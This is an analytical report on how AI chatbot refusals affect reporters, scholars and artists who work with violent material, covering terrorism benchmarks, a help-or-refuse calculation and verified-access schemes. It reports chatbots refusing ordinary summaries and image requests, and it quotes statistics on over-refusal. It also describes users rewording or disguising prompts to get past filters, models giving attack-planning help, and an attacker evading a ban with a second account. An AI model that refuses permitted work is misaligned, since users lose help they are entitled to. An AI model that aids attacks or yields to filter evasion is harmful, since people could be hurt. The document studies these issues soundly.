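El Touny, who regularly uses chatbots to summarise articles, was not reporting a story when Microsoft's Copilot refused to summarise material about the Gaza war. Copilot cited "blocked content" when it refused to summarise a *+972 Magazine* article about Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in the war. It also refused to summarise *Deadly Algorithms*, a report on AI in the war from the SETA Foundation, a think tank. Both publications were freely available. El Touny tried again before publishing an account of the refusals, and Copilot refused again. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material without warnings.

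Three competing products did the task, so Copilot's refusal was not inevitable, but its cause is less clear. El Touny suggests that Microsoft may have blocked the material because it was politically sensitive, the subject seemed hazardous or the article contained bloody pictures. A block on the particular websites could also explain the refusal. Asking Copilot to summarise an uncontroversial article from the same magazine would have helped distinguish these explanations.

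In Fair Observer's *Whose Safety?* (2026), a columnist describes a similar experience while following up a news story. After riots in Paris that followed a football match, the French government faced questions about the residence permit of Xenia Fedorova, a Russian commentator. The columnist asked Gemini in French what Fedorova had said about the violence, and it replied that it was only a language model and lacked the skills to answer. It gave a full answer to a similar question in English.

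This case is close to everyday reporting, because the question was about a public figure's remarks in a current story. But the English question, which asked what Fedorova had said that made officials react over her right to stay in France, was not a translation of the French one. The columnist describes only one attempt at each, so the difference could be due to the wording, the language or chance. Sending exact translations several times in each language would have been a better test. Gemini later attributed the refusal to a filter triggered by the word "violences" alongside Fedorova's name, but a chatbot's account of its own refusal is weak evidence. This bilingual writer had to ask only one extra question, but a reporter who worked only in French might have got no answer.

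Derala, who has written books on disinformation and the war in Ukraine, found that ChatGPT suddenly refused requests for pictures of futuristic warfare. ChatGPT cited the request's "association with scenes of warfare or combat", and Derala concluded that OpenAI had changed its policy during the morning. That is possible, but Taylor and colleagues describe artists who saw DALL-E 3 accept a prompt and then reject the same one, so a series of chance refusals could have looked much like a new policy.

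None of these accounts shows a reporter on a newsroom assignment. Few such accounts seem to have been published, but newsrooms have little reason to publicize their tools' failures, so we can infer little from the shortage about how often reporters meet refusals. Forum complaints about filter changes in late 2025 and 2026 usually lack the exact prompt, the product version and any repeated attempts, so they are useful mainly as suggestions for what to test.

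### Rewording and euphemism

The quickest response to a refusal is to rephrase the request, which often works. El Touny collected one case in which ChatGPT refused a question about the United States government's AI Action Plan, citing safety, then answered a rephrased version. Rewording is ordinary good practice when a prompt is ambiguous. A ChatGPT user in the Chicago study believed that a request for a portrait had been blocked because the word "headshot" also has a violent meaning, and choosing a clearer word would take almost no effort.

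Refusals are more disruptive when users can't tell which word caused them. Another user described redoing a message ten times to find out, which used up much of a limited message allowance. Repeated attempts may also put an account at risk. Users worried that each rejected prompt counted towards a hidden total that would lead to a ban, and one said it took five months to recover an account that OpenAI had closed over image prompts.

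Making a request clearer is different from disguising it. Some of the queer artists disguised their requests, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. A provider may struggle to distinguish the two in its records, because an honest novelist on a sixth attempt can look much like someone probing for a weakness.

Using euphemisms to avoid refusals also changes the material. A comedian's joke may depend on the exact word, and a reporter may be covering a dispute over whether that word is accurate. If a reporter replaces "massacre" with "incident" throughout a set of witness statements to get a summary, the summary will probably say "incident" too, and it may understate how serious the events were. The reporter then has to restore the terms and check the summary against the original statements, which could take longer than writing it by hand.

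### Leaving out the dark passage

Some writers use AI only for the nonviolent parts of a story. *Content Filter Policy for AI Writing Assistant*, an undated help page from the writing app Scene One, recommends something similar. Scene One accepts almost all kinds of stories, but the company that supplies its AI has a stricter filter and can cut off the app's access. When the filter flags a passage, the app can't generate or rephrase text from it. The page suggests generating from a different point in the story, or removing the problematic words and putting them back later.

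The app makes this easier by listing the categories that caused the flag, such as "violence/graphic", and it doesn't charge for a blocked request. But a model that hasn't been given the murder scene can't write its consequences well. It may have the victim's sister chatting cheerfully in the next scene, or leave out an injury that should affect how a character moves. The writer has to supply the missing facts or repair the continuity afterwards. This may be a minor chore for one short violent scene in a long novel, but it's more work in a novel about a siege, where there may be violence on almost every page.

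### Changing product or running a model at home

Another product may do the task, as three did in El Touny's case. Products differ far more in practice than in their written rules. Gao and colleagues excluded NovelAI's forum from their Reddit study because they found that the service, which generates stories and images, had almost no content moderation. Derala also mentioned being able to move to a "more liberal" platform.

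Switching to another tool may require a second subscription, and the user has to learn how the new tool behaves. Another company will also hold any confidential documents the user shares, which is a problem for reporters. Some people can't switch. El Touny raises the case of someone whose organisation or country offers only Copilot. A newsroom that has approved only one product for security reasons would be in the same position.

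The most permissive product may also produce poor results. Several of the queer artists preferred the strange, unfinished look of older image generators to DALL-E 3's polished pictures. But companies can withdraw old models, and OpenAI had already stopped offering its DALL-E 2 website when the study appeared.

Running an open-weight model locally removes that risk and keeps documents on the user's own computer. The user needs suitable hardware and some technical skill, and a model small enough for a laptop usually writes worse than a leading commercial one. It may still refuse, as the small Llama models did in the gun violence study. Some users choose versions with the safety training removed, which are also easier to misuse.

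### Working by hand and giving up subjects

Writers who do the refused part by hand have full control over it, but they lose whatever the AI would have contributed. The comedians lost less than their complaints might suggest, because they were already writing most of the funny lines themselves. One said the chatbot could help with a setup, but "more often than not" the comedian supplied the punchline. A reporter with an hour to read a 200-page report on a war loses far more, because without a summary they may have to skim the report and miss something.

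Working by hand is also emotionally taxing. El Touny notes that summaries can protect journalists' and researchers' health as well as save them time.

The last adaptation is to stop trying. A former DALL-E user in the Chicago study described thinking of an idea, "becoming afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and then not trying anything. The user eventually gave up the tool. An artist who abandons a commission for this reason loses income, while one who avoids a subject may make a safer picture, and nobody would know that refusals had shaped it.

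When users stop asking for material that a product often refuses, its refusal rate falls even if the product is just as strict. Suppose a group of illustrators sends 100 requests in a month, 20 of them for scenes of war, and the product refuses half of the war scenes. The refusal rate is 10%. The next month they send the same 80 other requests but only four for war scenes, and the product again refuses half of those. The rate falls to 2 in 84, or about 2.4%, because the illustrators have abandoned 16 pictures. A provider that watched only its refusal rate could mistake this for progress. It would have to ask the illustrators what they had stopped requesting to learn about the abandoned pictures.

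## What changes when a user claims a professional purpose

A user who is refused can explain why they are asking. A novelist may mention their novel, and a terrorism scholar may mention their university. The system can't check these claims, but experiments show that they change what models do. Whether models should respond differently depends on how many dishonest users would make the same claim and how much harm they could do with the answer.

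### The terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, tested 27 leading models for *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). Its researchers drew almost 2,500 requests from real terrorist use cases, sent each one once and graded the replies.

The researchers framed requests in three ways while keeping the technical content the same. The user admitted wanting to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user admitted wanting to cause harm and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher.

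The press release gives no figure for the neutral framing, so the increase is hard to interpret. If the neutral rate was close to 17%, claiming to be a researcher got the user much more help. If it was close to 42%, the claim made almost no difference, and the increase came mainly from how the models responded to the other user's confession.

A rough calculation favours the second reading. The German broadcaster DW reported that 32% of all requests produced "genuinely usable" information. If the overall compliance rate was also about 32% and the three framings were equally common, the neutral rate would have been about 37%. The confession would then account for most of the gap. But usable information and compliance are different measures, so this is only a guess.

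The benchmark can't measure over-refusal, because the researchers chose every request for being harmful. A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight model Falcon3 ranked safest, but that ranking doesn't show how well either would serve a terrorism scholar. If a genuine researcher sent one of these requests and got a useful answer, the benchmark would count it as a failure. That scoring is reasonable for bomb-making instructions, but it can't record a benefit that might justify a less dangerous answer.

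Refusal rates also varied widely by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. Tech Against Terrorism advises developers to extend refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats. Another 15% of all replies opened with a refusal but then supplied the content.

Two of the 27 models had been altered to remove their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. They raised the averages, but by at most about seven percentage points because there were only two of them.

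A larger run in October covered more than 130 models. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, three in five failed. A model failed if it gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100. A model could refuse nearly everything and still fail, so the result doesn't mean that three in five answers were dangerous.

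Leading commercial models still give help with planning attacks. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got such help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

### The demand for total refusal

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with the broadcaster CNN to test ten popular chatbots and published the results in *Killer Apps* in March 2026. The researchers posed as users interested in committing violence.

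Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes how ten chatbots responded to scenarios that included school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. The prompts contained clues such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of misogynist forums. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its responses.

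Imran Ahmed, who heads CCDH, wrote that the requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal". That is a reasonable standard for someone who has just hinted at a massacre, but it would be a bad one for everyone who asks about the same subjects. For example, ChatGPT gave maps of a high school campus to a user interested in school violence. A reporter covering a shooting might need the same maps to explain how pupils escaped.

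A company could improve its result in this study by refusing all questions about school buildings. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it would not measure how those refusals affected them. This also weakens one of CCDH's conclusions: "The guardrails exist. Most companies are choosing not to use them." Claude's results show that a chatbot can refuse more often than most of its rivals, but not how many harmless requests it refuses as a result.

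Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* called the findings eyebrow-raising but apparently limited in scope and statistical rigour. The findings are also becoming outdated. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported that Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and that Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests.

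### Football fans and refusals

Personal details unrelated to danger can change whether a model refuses a request, as the audits of political subjects found. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) had simulated users introduce themselves to GPT-3.5 and then make a request that it sometimes refused. ChatGPT wrote the introductions, which covered age, gender, ethnicity, politics and favourite American football team. The researchers sent more than 225,000 requests.

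On political subjects, GPT-3.5 refused more often when the request didn't match the user's politics:

| Request | Refusals, conservative users | Refusals, liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument or policy | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal argument or policy | 68% | 40% |

It also tended to treat fans of a team with a conservative following more like conservatives, though the correlation was moderate (0.42). It refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often across all types of request.

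The researchers also asked for dangerous or illegal information. The users' politics made no significant difference to these requests, but GPT-3.5 refused younger, female and Asian-American users more often. These results are less certain because, when Li, Chen and Saphra compared two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group, the refusal rates for these requests differed significantly between the sets. Some of the gaps between groups may therefore have come from the particular biographical introductions that ChatGPT wrote.

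The study found that a user's introduction can change a model's answer even when it contains no evidence about whether the user is dangerous. The study used an old model and did not test the effect of stating a profession, so its figures can't be used to estimate what a journalist would gain by mentioning a newspaper.

### When helping is better than refusing

A simple calculation shows what a provider would need to know to decide well. It uses four quantities:

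- p is the chance that the person asking is malicious, given everything the provider knows.
- B is the benefit of the answer to a genuine user.
- H is the harm if a malicious user succeeds.
- u is the uplift, which here means how much the answer raises a malicious user's chance of success.

A genuine user, who turns up with probability 1 − p, gains B. A malicious one, who turns up with probability p, adds an expected harm of u × H. If a refusal counts as zero, helping is better when

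(1 − p)B > puH

Rearranging this gives a threshold for p:

p < B / (B + uH)

In the invented examples below, B is always 1, which might stand for an afternoon of saved work. H is measured in the same unit.

| Invented example | u | H | uH | Help if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massacre scene for a novel | 1 in 100 million | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Analysis of why an attack succeeded | 1 in 10 million | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 91% |
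| 1,000 recruitment posts for a real extremist group | 1 in 100 | 30,000 | 300 | 0.33% |
| Working instructions for a bomb | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The massacre scene gives an attacker almost nothing to use. Writing such scenes would be better than refusing even if nine in ten of the people who requested them were malicious, so the novelist doesn't need a credential. The same is true of most fiction and analysis, which also give an attacker almost nothing to use. Refusing the bomb instructions would be the better policy even if only one in 5,000 users were malicious.

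A provider that objects to weighing a novelist's saved afternoon against other people's lives can give harm more weight. Multiplying H by 100 lowers the threshold to 50% for the massacre scene and 9% for the analysis. Both thresholds are probably still well above the real share of malicious users.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows p. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists over 30 cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which people used AI for practical help with terrorism or mass violence. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* opens with the arrest of a teenager in Montreal whom police suspect of planning a school attack, allegedly with the help of AI. Such cases show that malicious users exist, but estimating p would also require a count of the people who asked similar questions for good reasons.

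A provider often doesn't need a precise value for p. For the massacre scene, it makes no difference whether p is 0.001% or 10%. The exact figure matters most when it is close to the threshold.

Uplift can also build up over a conversation. One reply may identify a building, another its entrances and a third its busiest hour. Each fact might be easy to find, but together they could form part of a plan. A provider would miss this if it calculated u separately for each reply rather than for the whole conversation.

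### Why a check is worth more than a claim

New information about a user helps only if it distinguishes honest users from malicious ones. Suppose 10,000 people ask for the recruitment posts and 100 of them are malicious, so p is 1%. Half of each group say they are researchers. The provider also offers a check, which 80% of honest users and 2% of malicious users pass.

| Invented example | Honest users | Malicious users | Chance of malice |
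|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| Those who say they are researchers | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| Those who pass the check | 7,920 | 2 | 0.025% |
| Those who don't pass it | 1,980 | 98 | 4.7% |

Claiming a professional purpose does not change the probability that a user is malicious. Passing the verification check lowers the odds of malice from 1:99 to 1:3,960, because honest users are 40 times as likely to pass as malicious users (80% compared with 2%).

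This changes the decision about the recruitment posts, which have a threshold of 0.33%. The provider should refuse if p is 1% but help if p is 0.025%.

The same check isn't strong enough for the bomb instructions, even if only 1% of the people asking for them are malicious. Among people who pass, p is still 0.025%, which is above the threshold of about 0.01%. If honest users still passed 80% of the time, the check would have to let through fewer than about 0.8% of malicious users.

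Once people learn that claiming a professional purpose works, the claim can become evidence of malice. Suppose 90% of malicious users start claiming to be researchers, while only 30% of honest users bother to do so. The claim would then triple the odds that a user is malicious, and a provider that gave claimants extra help would be favoring a group more dangerous than average.

An admission of harmful intent is different because honest users seldom make one, so models should become more cautious when someone says they want to kill people. The drop from 42% to 17% in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark was in the right direction. But both rates are far too high for requests as dangerous as the bomb instructions, and closing the gap would not help if the model still answered.

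The clues in CCDH's prompts should change p in the same way. Suppose a campus map raises an attacker's chance of success by 1 in 100,000 and H is again 1,000,000. Then uH is 10 and the threshold is about 9%. For someone who has just talked about shooting classmates, p is probably above the threshold, while for a reporter who asks for the map to illustrate an article, it is almost certainly below. The reporter doesn't have to prove their profession, because p is already low when the user hasn't said anything threatening.

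The value of a check also depends on how often people can retry it. If each attempt gave a malicious user an independent 2% chance of passing, 50 attempts would give a 64% chance of passing at least once. The check would barely distinguish malicious users from honest ones. Opening a new account can be an easy way to try again. Security Management reports that the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, got round a ban from ChatGPT by creating a second account.

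Checks also disadvantage some honest people. In the table, 1,980 honest users don't pass, perhaps because they are freelancers, work for a small publication or don't want to give an AI company their identity. The chance of malice among users who don't pass is 4.7%, almost five times higher than before the check. That is still far below the 99% threshold for a massacre scene, so a provider would have little reason to tighten its rules on low-risk requests. If it did, verified access for some professionals would make life harder for the rest.

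### What an unverified explanation can still do

An explanation can be useful even when it gives no evidence of honesty, because it tells the model what kind of answer the user needs. With no other context, a model might read "Describe how the character builds the bomb" as a request for technical accuracy. If the user adds that the scene is about a frightened teenager who nearly backs out, the model can leave out quantities and a working method, which the scene doesn't need, and concentrate on the shaking hands, the smell in the garage and the noise of a neighbour coming home.

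The user's explanation raises B by making the answer more useful to a novelist, while u stays near zero. If the explanation is a lie, a malicious user receives a scene about a frightened teenager, which is little help with an attack, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to believe the user.

The decision is therefore better made for each possible answer than for the request as a whole. Suppose p is 1%, a scene without a recipe is worth 1 to a genuine novelist, and a scene with a working recipe is worth 1.05 because it is slightly more authentic. With the uH figures from the earlier examples, the scene without the recipe has an expected value of about 0.99, and the scene with it about −99. Refusing is worth 0, so the best choice is to write the scene without the recipe, whoever the user is.

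A scholar who asks how a group organised its attacks could get an answer about leadership, money and police mistakes, or a set of tips. If the scholar says they are writing a chapter on why the police missed the warning signs, the model has good reason to give the first answer. Training a model to make such distinctions consistently is difficult, but they don't have to depend on who the scholar is.

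The model should tell users when it leaves something out, because they can't otherwise tell that anything is missing. A short note that the answer omits technical details would barely help an attacker.

### Propaganda for a film or a study

Propaganda is a harder case because the text itself can do harm. Even in a film, a recruiter's speech can persuade a viewer. There is also a real risk that the person asking is an extremist. According to DW, extremists already use AI for propaganda, and attack planning is the newer worry.

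Suppose a screenwriter needs a two-minute speech for the leader of an invented movement, good enough for the audience to understand why the other characters follow him. A model can tie the speech to the plot, let another character interrupt, and build it on grievances from the film's world. Extremists already have plenty of real speeches to copy, so this one probably adds little. If uH is 0.5, the threshold is 67%, and the screenwriter should get the speech without proving anything.

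Someone who thinks that a fresh, well-written speech is much more dangerous might set uH at 200, which would put the threshold at about 0.5%. With p at 1%, the model should then refuse. The two sides disagree about how persuasive the speech would be outside the film. Checking the screenwriter's employer can't settle that, because someone could cut a genuine screenwriter's speech out of the finished film and post it online. The formula assumes that answers to honest users do no harm, so it leaves out this kind of harm. When an honest user plans to publish the text, a provider has to subtract that expected harm from B.

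A study may need something closer to real propaganda. Suppose a scholar is training a program to detect recruitment by an existing group and asks for 1,000 posts in the group's own voice. Setting the posts in a story would make them useless, because they have to stand alone and sound authentic, which is also what a recruiter would want. This request appeared in the invented examples, where an unverified claim was not enough to justify writing the posts but a good check was.

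The case for generating posts is weaker if an archive of the group's real posts would serve the scholar almost as well, because B is then smaller. Labelling existing posts is a different request with a much lower u, and the scholar should be able to get that help without a credential, even if the posts are vile.

Journalists face a similar problem with documents from criminal cases. Suppose police find a bomb-making manual in a suspect's flat and a reporter asks a model about it. The model could safely discuss the manual's likely date, its political language and which parts the author seems to have copied from older texts. The reporter might also want to know whether a bomb built from the manual would have worked. A detailed answer would have to identify any mistakes in the instructions, and anyone else with the manual could use that answer to correct them.

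Given the invented figures, that answer would be too dangerous to give even to a reporter who had passed the check. A forensic expert could tell the reporter whether the device was viable without explaining why, which would be enough for most news stories.

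## Verified access for professionals

OpenAI and Anthropic now check the identity and work of some security specialists and biologists, and loosen certain restrictions for those who pass. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to offer a scheme to relax limits on violent or extremist material for journalists, scholars or artists.

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, media organisations, fact-checkers and independent researchers can apply to use a detector for the hidden watermark that Anthropic's newest models leave in their text. EU law requires Anthropic to offer the detector. A reporter could use it to find out whether Claude probably helped write a leaked memo, but it wouldn't change what Claude refuses.

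### Schemes for security specialists

A company may hire testers to find out whether thieves could break into its network. The testers have the company's permission but use the same methods as thieves, so a model that refuses everything resembling an attack is of little use to them.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that OpenAI's scheme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers. The main tiers are now Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's guide *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, describes three tiers.

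| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing, with access to specialised models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to attacks |
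| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids |

Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier. OpenAI checks their government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and a description of their security work. Its Red Team tier requires evidence of competence. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough, but a recognised testing certificate, credit for reporting a software flaw, or a redacted report on an earlier test can qualify.

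Approval removes only some refusals. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious intent. It also warns approved users that its filters may still block permitted work. OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for users who have only Daybreak Blue access.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Neither company's guide gives the number of applicants or the share of honest applicants who fail, so outsiders can't work out how well the checks distinguish honest applicants from impostors. OpenAI has admitted one fault in its verification process. After correcting it, the company removed access from the affected individual accounts and invited their owners to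 reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

### Biology and free academic accounts

Biologists have a similar problem, because work on a virus can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications from organisations whose research purpose fits their institutional mission. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity, employer and authority to apply. The approved uses include vaccine development, public health and biosecurity. History and journalism aren't listed, so a historian writing about a biological attack would probably struggle to qualify.

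OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an earlier scheme for selected institutions. The scheme let models give more detailed answers on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, but still blocked anything connected with weapons. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". GPT-Rosalind, a specialised biology model, is open only to eligible institutions, which apply through a separate form, OpenAI's *Request access*.

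Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions. Fable, for the general public, has strict filters on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser ones for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams get access to Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program and biologists through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The security programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a terrorism scholar admitted to it would still face the ordinary limits on extremist material.

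Several other programmes for researchers make AI cheaper without loosening its rules. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers offers free access to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers at selected institutions, and its Researcher Access Program gives qualifying projects API credits, according to R&D World. Anthropic has opened 10,000 free or discounted places to academic and non-profit laboratories. According to its announcement, Fable will continue to block professional biology, even for these laboratories. A sociologist with a free account from such a programme would save money but should expect the same refusals when coding interviews with survivors.

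### Age checks

The check most relevant to fiction is an age check. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would estimate whether each account belonged to someone under 18, based on signals such as the subjects a user discusses and the times of day they use ChatGPT. If the estimate indicates that a user may be a minor, ChatGPT switches them to a version for teenagers, which may reduce graphic violence and violent roleplay.

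An adult horror writer whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can prove their age to Persona, an identity-checking company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate, so readers cannot tell how many adult writers get the teenage version.

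Passing the age check only restores the normal adult service. OpenAI had planned to go further with an "adult mode" for erotic conversations, but The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported in March that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. A similar mode for fictional gore would resemble the opt-in proposed by the researchers who worked with queer artists, and the age check could keep children from using it.

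### Why security came first

The companies don't explain in their guides why they have no scheme for journalists, scholars or artists, but some likely reasons are clear. By the middle of 2026, models had become dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos wrote attack code for a known flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes. Strict filters kept such abilities from criminals, but also from the people who protect hospitals and power companies.

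Giving cybersecurity defenders access can reduce the danger. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the company's first restricted release as a chance for defenders to fix software flaws before attackers had equally capable models. A scholar who works out how an extremist group recruits might also prevent some harm, though less directly, but writing a massacre scene for a novel doesn't protect people from violence.

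Security work also has a fairly clear test of legitimacy. Testers must own the system they attack or have its owner's permission, and public registers list many of the firms that do this work. Extremism research has no equivalent, because a movement has no owner who can authorise a scholar to study it. Novelists are even harder to verify, because writing a novel requires no licence, employer or permission.

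There is also less need for a verification scheme, because by the earlier calculation most violent fiction and analysis should be available to anyone. Verification would matter only for a few riskier requests, such as realistic recruitment posts.

### Releases to chosen partners

Anyone in an eligible group can apply for verified access. This differs from a release to chosen partners, where the company, sometimes together with a government, decides who may use a new model at all.

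*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes two such releases on one day in June. At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could again supply Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers, two weeks after the Commerce Department had effectively banned the model. In September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

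A release limited to selected partners can later become a verification scheme. In June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing, its programme for selected defenders of important software. Vetted security teams and biologists can now apply to use Mythos 5's successor. Anthropic and the US government still jointly review every application for the company's highest security tier.

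That arrangement would be a serious problem for the press. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to the June releases because there were "just appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out". If officials also helped decide which newspapers got a less restricted model, they could favour the ones that covered the administration kindly. Even if they never did, an editor might hesitate to publish a critical story while the newspaper's application was pending.

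### Researchers who lost their social media accounts

Social media companies have already had to distinguish extremists from the people who study them. In November 2019 Telegram and the EU police agency Europol acted together against Islamic State propaganda, and dozens of researchers lost their accounts. *Highly nuanced policy is very difficult to apply at scale* (Zelin, 2023) reports a survey of people in the field about such losses. Of the 44 genuine respondents, about one in six worked in journalism, and 56.8% said a platform had taken down one of their accounts or something they had stored online.

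Zelin publicised the survey on Twitter and on Jihadology, a website that archives jihadist material. People who had lost accounts may have been more likely to answer, so the share across the whole field might be lower. The losses could still be severe. Google wiped the online storage of a project that tracks prosecutions for political violence, which set the team back five months and led some members to quit. WhatsApp banned Zelin four times in 2021 for following jihadist groups. The first ban lasted a couple of hours and the last one three months, even though Zelin was in contact with senior staff. After the third ban, 24 of the jihadist accounts Zelin had been following were still active.

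Telegram handled the problem better. Researchers could write from an institutional email address, give their phone number and a short biography, and link to proof of their work. Telegram restored Zelin's account after six hours. It then added such researchers to a whitelist of trusted accounts, and they have not faced repeated bans.

Zelin proposes that other companies do the same through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body whose members already share digital fingerprints of terrorist material. Member companies would consult an anonymised list of researchers, which independent researchers could apply to join.

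The survey itself had to verify its respondents, because seven of the 51 people who filled it in were extremists trying to spoil the results. Zelin screened them out with questions about their names, employers and institutional email addresses. Such questions work against trolls, but a careful impostor might answer them convincingly, and they would also shut out honest researchers who have no institution.

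Zelin and some of the respondents foresaw this unfairness. Meili Criezis, a doctoral researcher, expected a whitelist to favour people with an institutional affiliation, and had felt at risk even giving Telegram a username and a fake phone number. Zelin also worried about inequalities between senior and junior researchers, and between the West and the Global South. All the forum's members appeared to be Western companies, so its list wouldn't help anyone banned from a non-Western platform.

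A social media whitelist for researchers is less risky than verified access to an AI model, because it only lets them keep viewing what extremists have already posted. AI companies could do something similar by agreeing not to suspend approved scholars for uploading extremist posts, while keeping the same limits on what the model will write for them as for anyone else. This would give some security to scholars who worry about being banned, though the model might still refuse to categorize the posts.

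In the EU, national regulators can approve "vetted researchers" under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The largest platforms must then give these researchers internal data for studies of risks to society. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. This route opened in October 2025, nearly three years after the law came into force.

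A separate rule in the same article covers public data and doesn't require researchers to hold a university post. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to such data.

Article 40 covers platforms' data and does not require any AI model to answer a question. As a precedent, though, it has a clear advantage over a company's own whitelist, because a platform cannot simply leave out its critics. But vetted status again depends on belonging to an institution, and a legal right can take years to become useful, which would be too slow for a reporter with a deadline.

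### A reporter, an exile and a novelist

If an AI company opened a scheme for people who work with violent material and ran it like the existing security schemes, a staff reporter at a national newspaper would get access most easily. The newspaper could supply its legal name, address and registration number, and an administrator could add the reporter to the approved group. Even a two-day review would be too slow for breaking news, so the newspaper would have to apply in advance.

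Confidential files would be the reporter's first problem. Suppose a soldier has described a massacre on condition of anonymity, and the reporter uploads the statement for a summary. The Cyber Verification Program generally requires members to let Anthropic retain their data, and the standard retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. By default, the program also requires human review of conversations that automated systems flag. Those systems could easily flag a detailed account of a massacre, and someone at Anthropic might then read what the soldier had told only the reporter.

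Anthropic is developing an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which a customer stores the data in its own cloud account. By default, the customer's staff would do any human review. That would suit a newspaper with lawyers and a technical department, but a freelancer would probably struggle to run it alone.

An exiled freelancer may not pass the identity check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the company accepts original government photo IDs from most countries but rejects expired documents, photocopies and employee badges. The freelancer's only passport may have expired, and they would have to ask the government they fled to renew it. A press card from a journalists' union wouldn't help, because it isn't a government ID. OpenAI's individual security scheme also isn't available in every region.

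Passing the check would also put the freelancer at risk by creating a record that links their legal name to an account used to investigate a government. Persona holds the ID and selfie for Anthropic, which says it won't share identity data with others except where valid legal process requires it. This is a normal promise for a company, but a court could still order disclosure. An exile who publishes under a false name may reasonably decide that an AI summary isn't worth that risk.

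A hostile state could also make the check misleading. If a court at home had convicted the freelancer of supporting terrorism for interviewing rebels, a search of public records would make them look more dangerous than an impostor with a clean record. A press-freedom organisation or a former editor could vouch for them instead. The AI company would then only need to know that a trusted organisation had approved the person, much as in Zelin's anonymised list. But the organisation would hold the real names and have to protect them from the same state.

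Self-published novelists have nobody to vouch for them. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently. A book on sale in an online shop is easy to check but also easy to fake, since anyone can publish one there, even one written by a model. Requiring good sales or reviews would exclude everyone working on a first novel. Ordinary rules that allow violent fiction, with an age check for the most graphic scenes, serve these novelists better.

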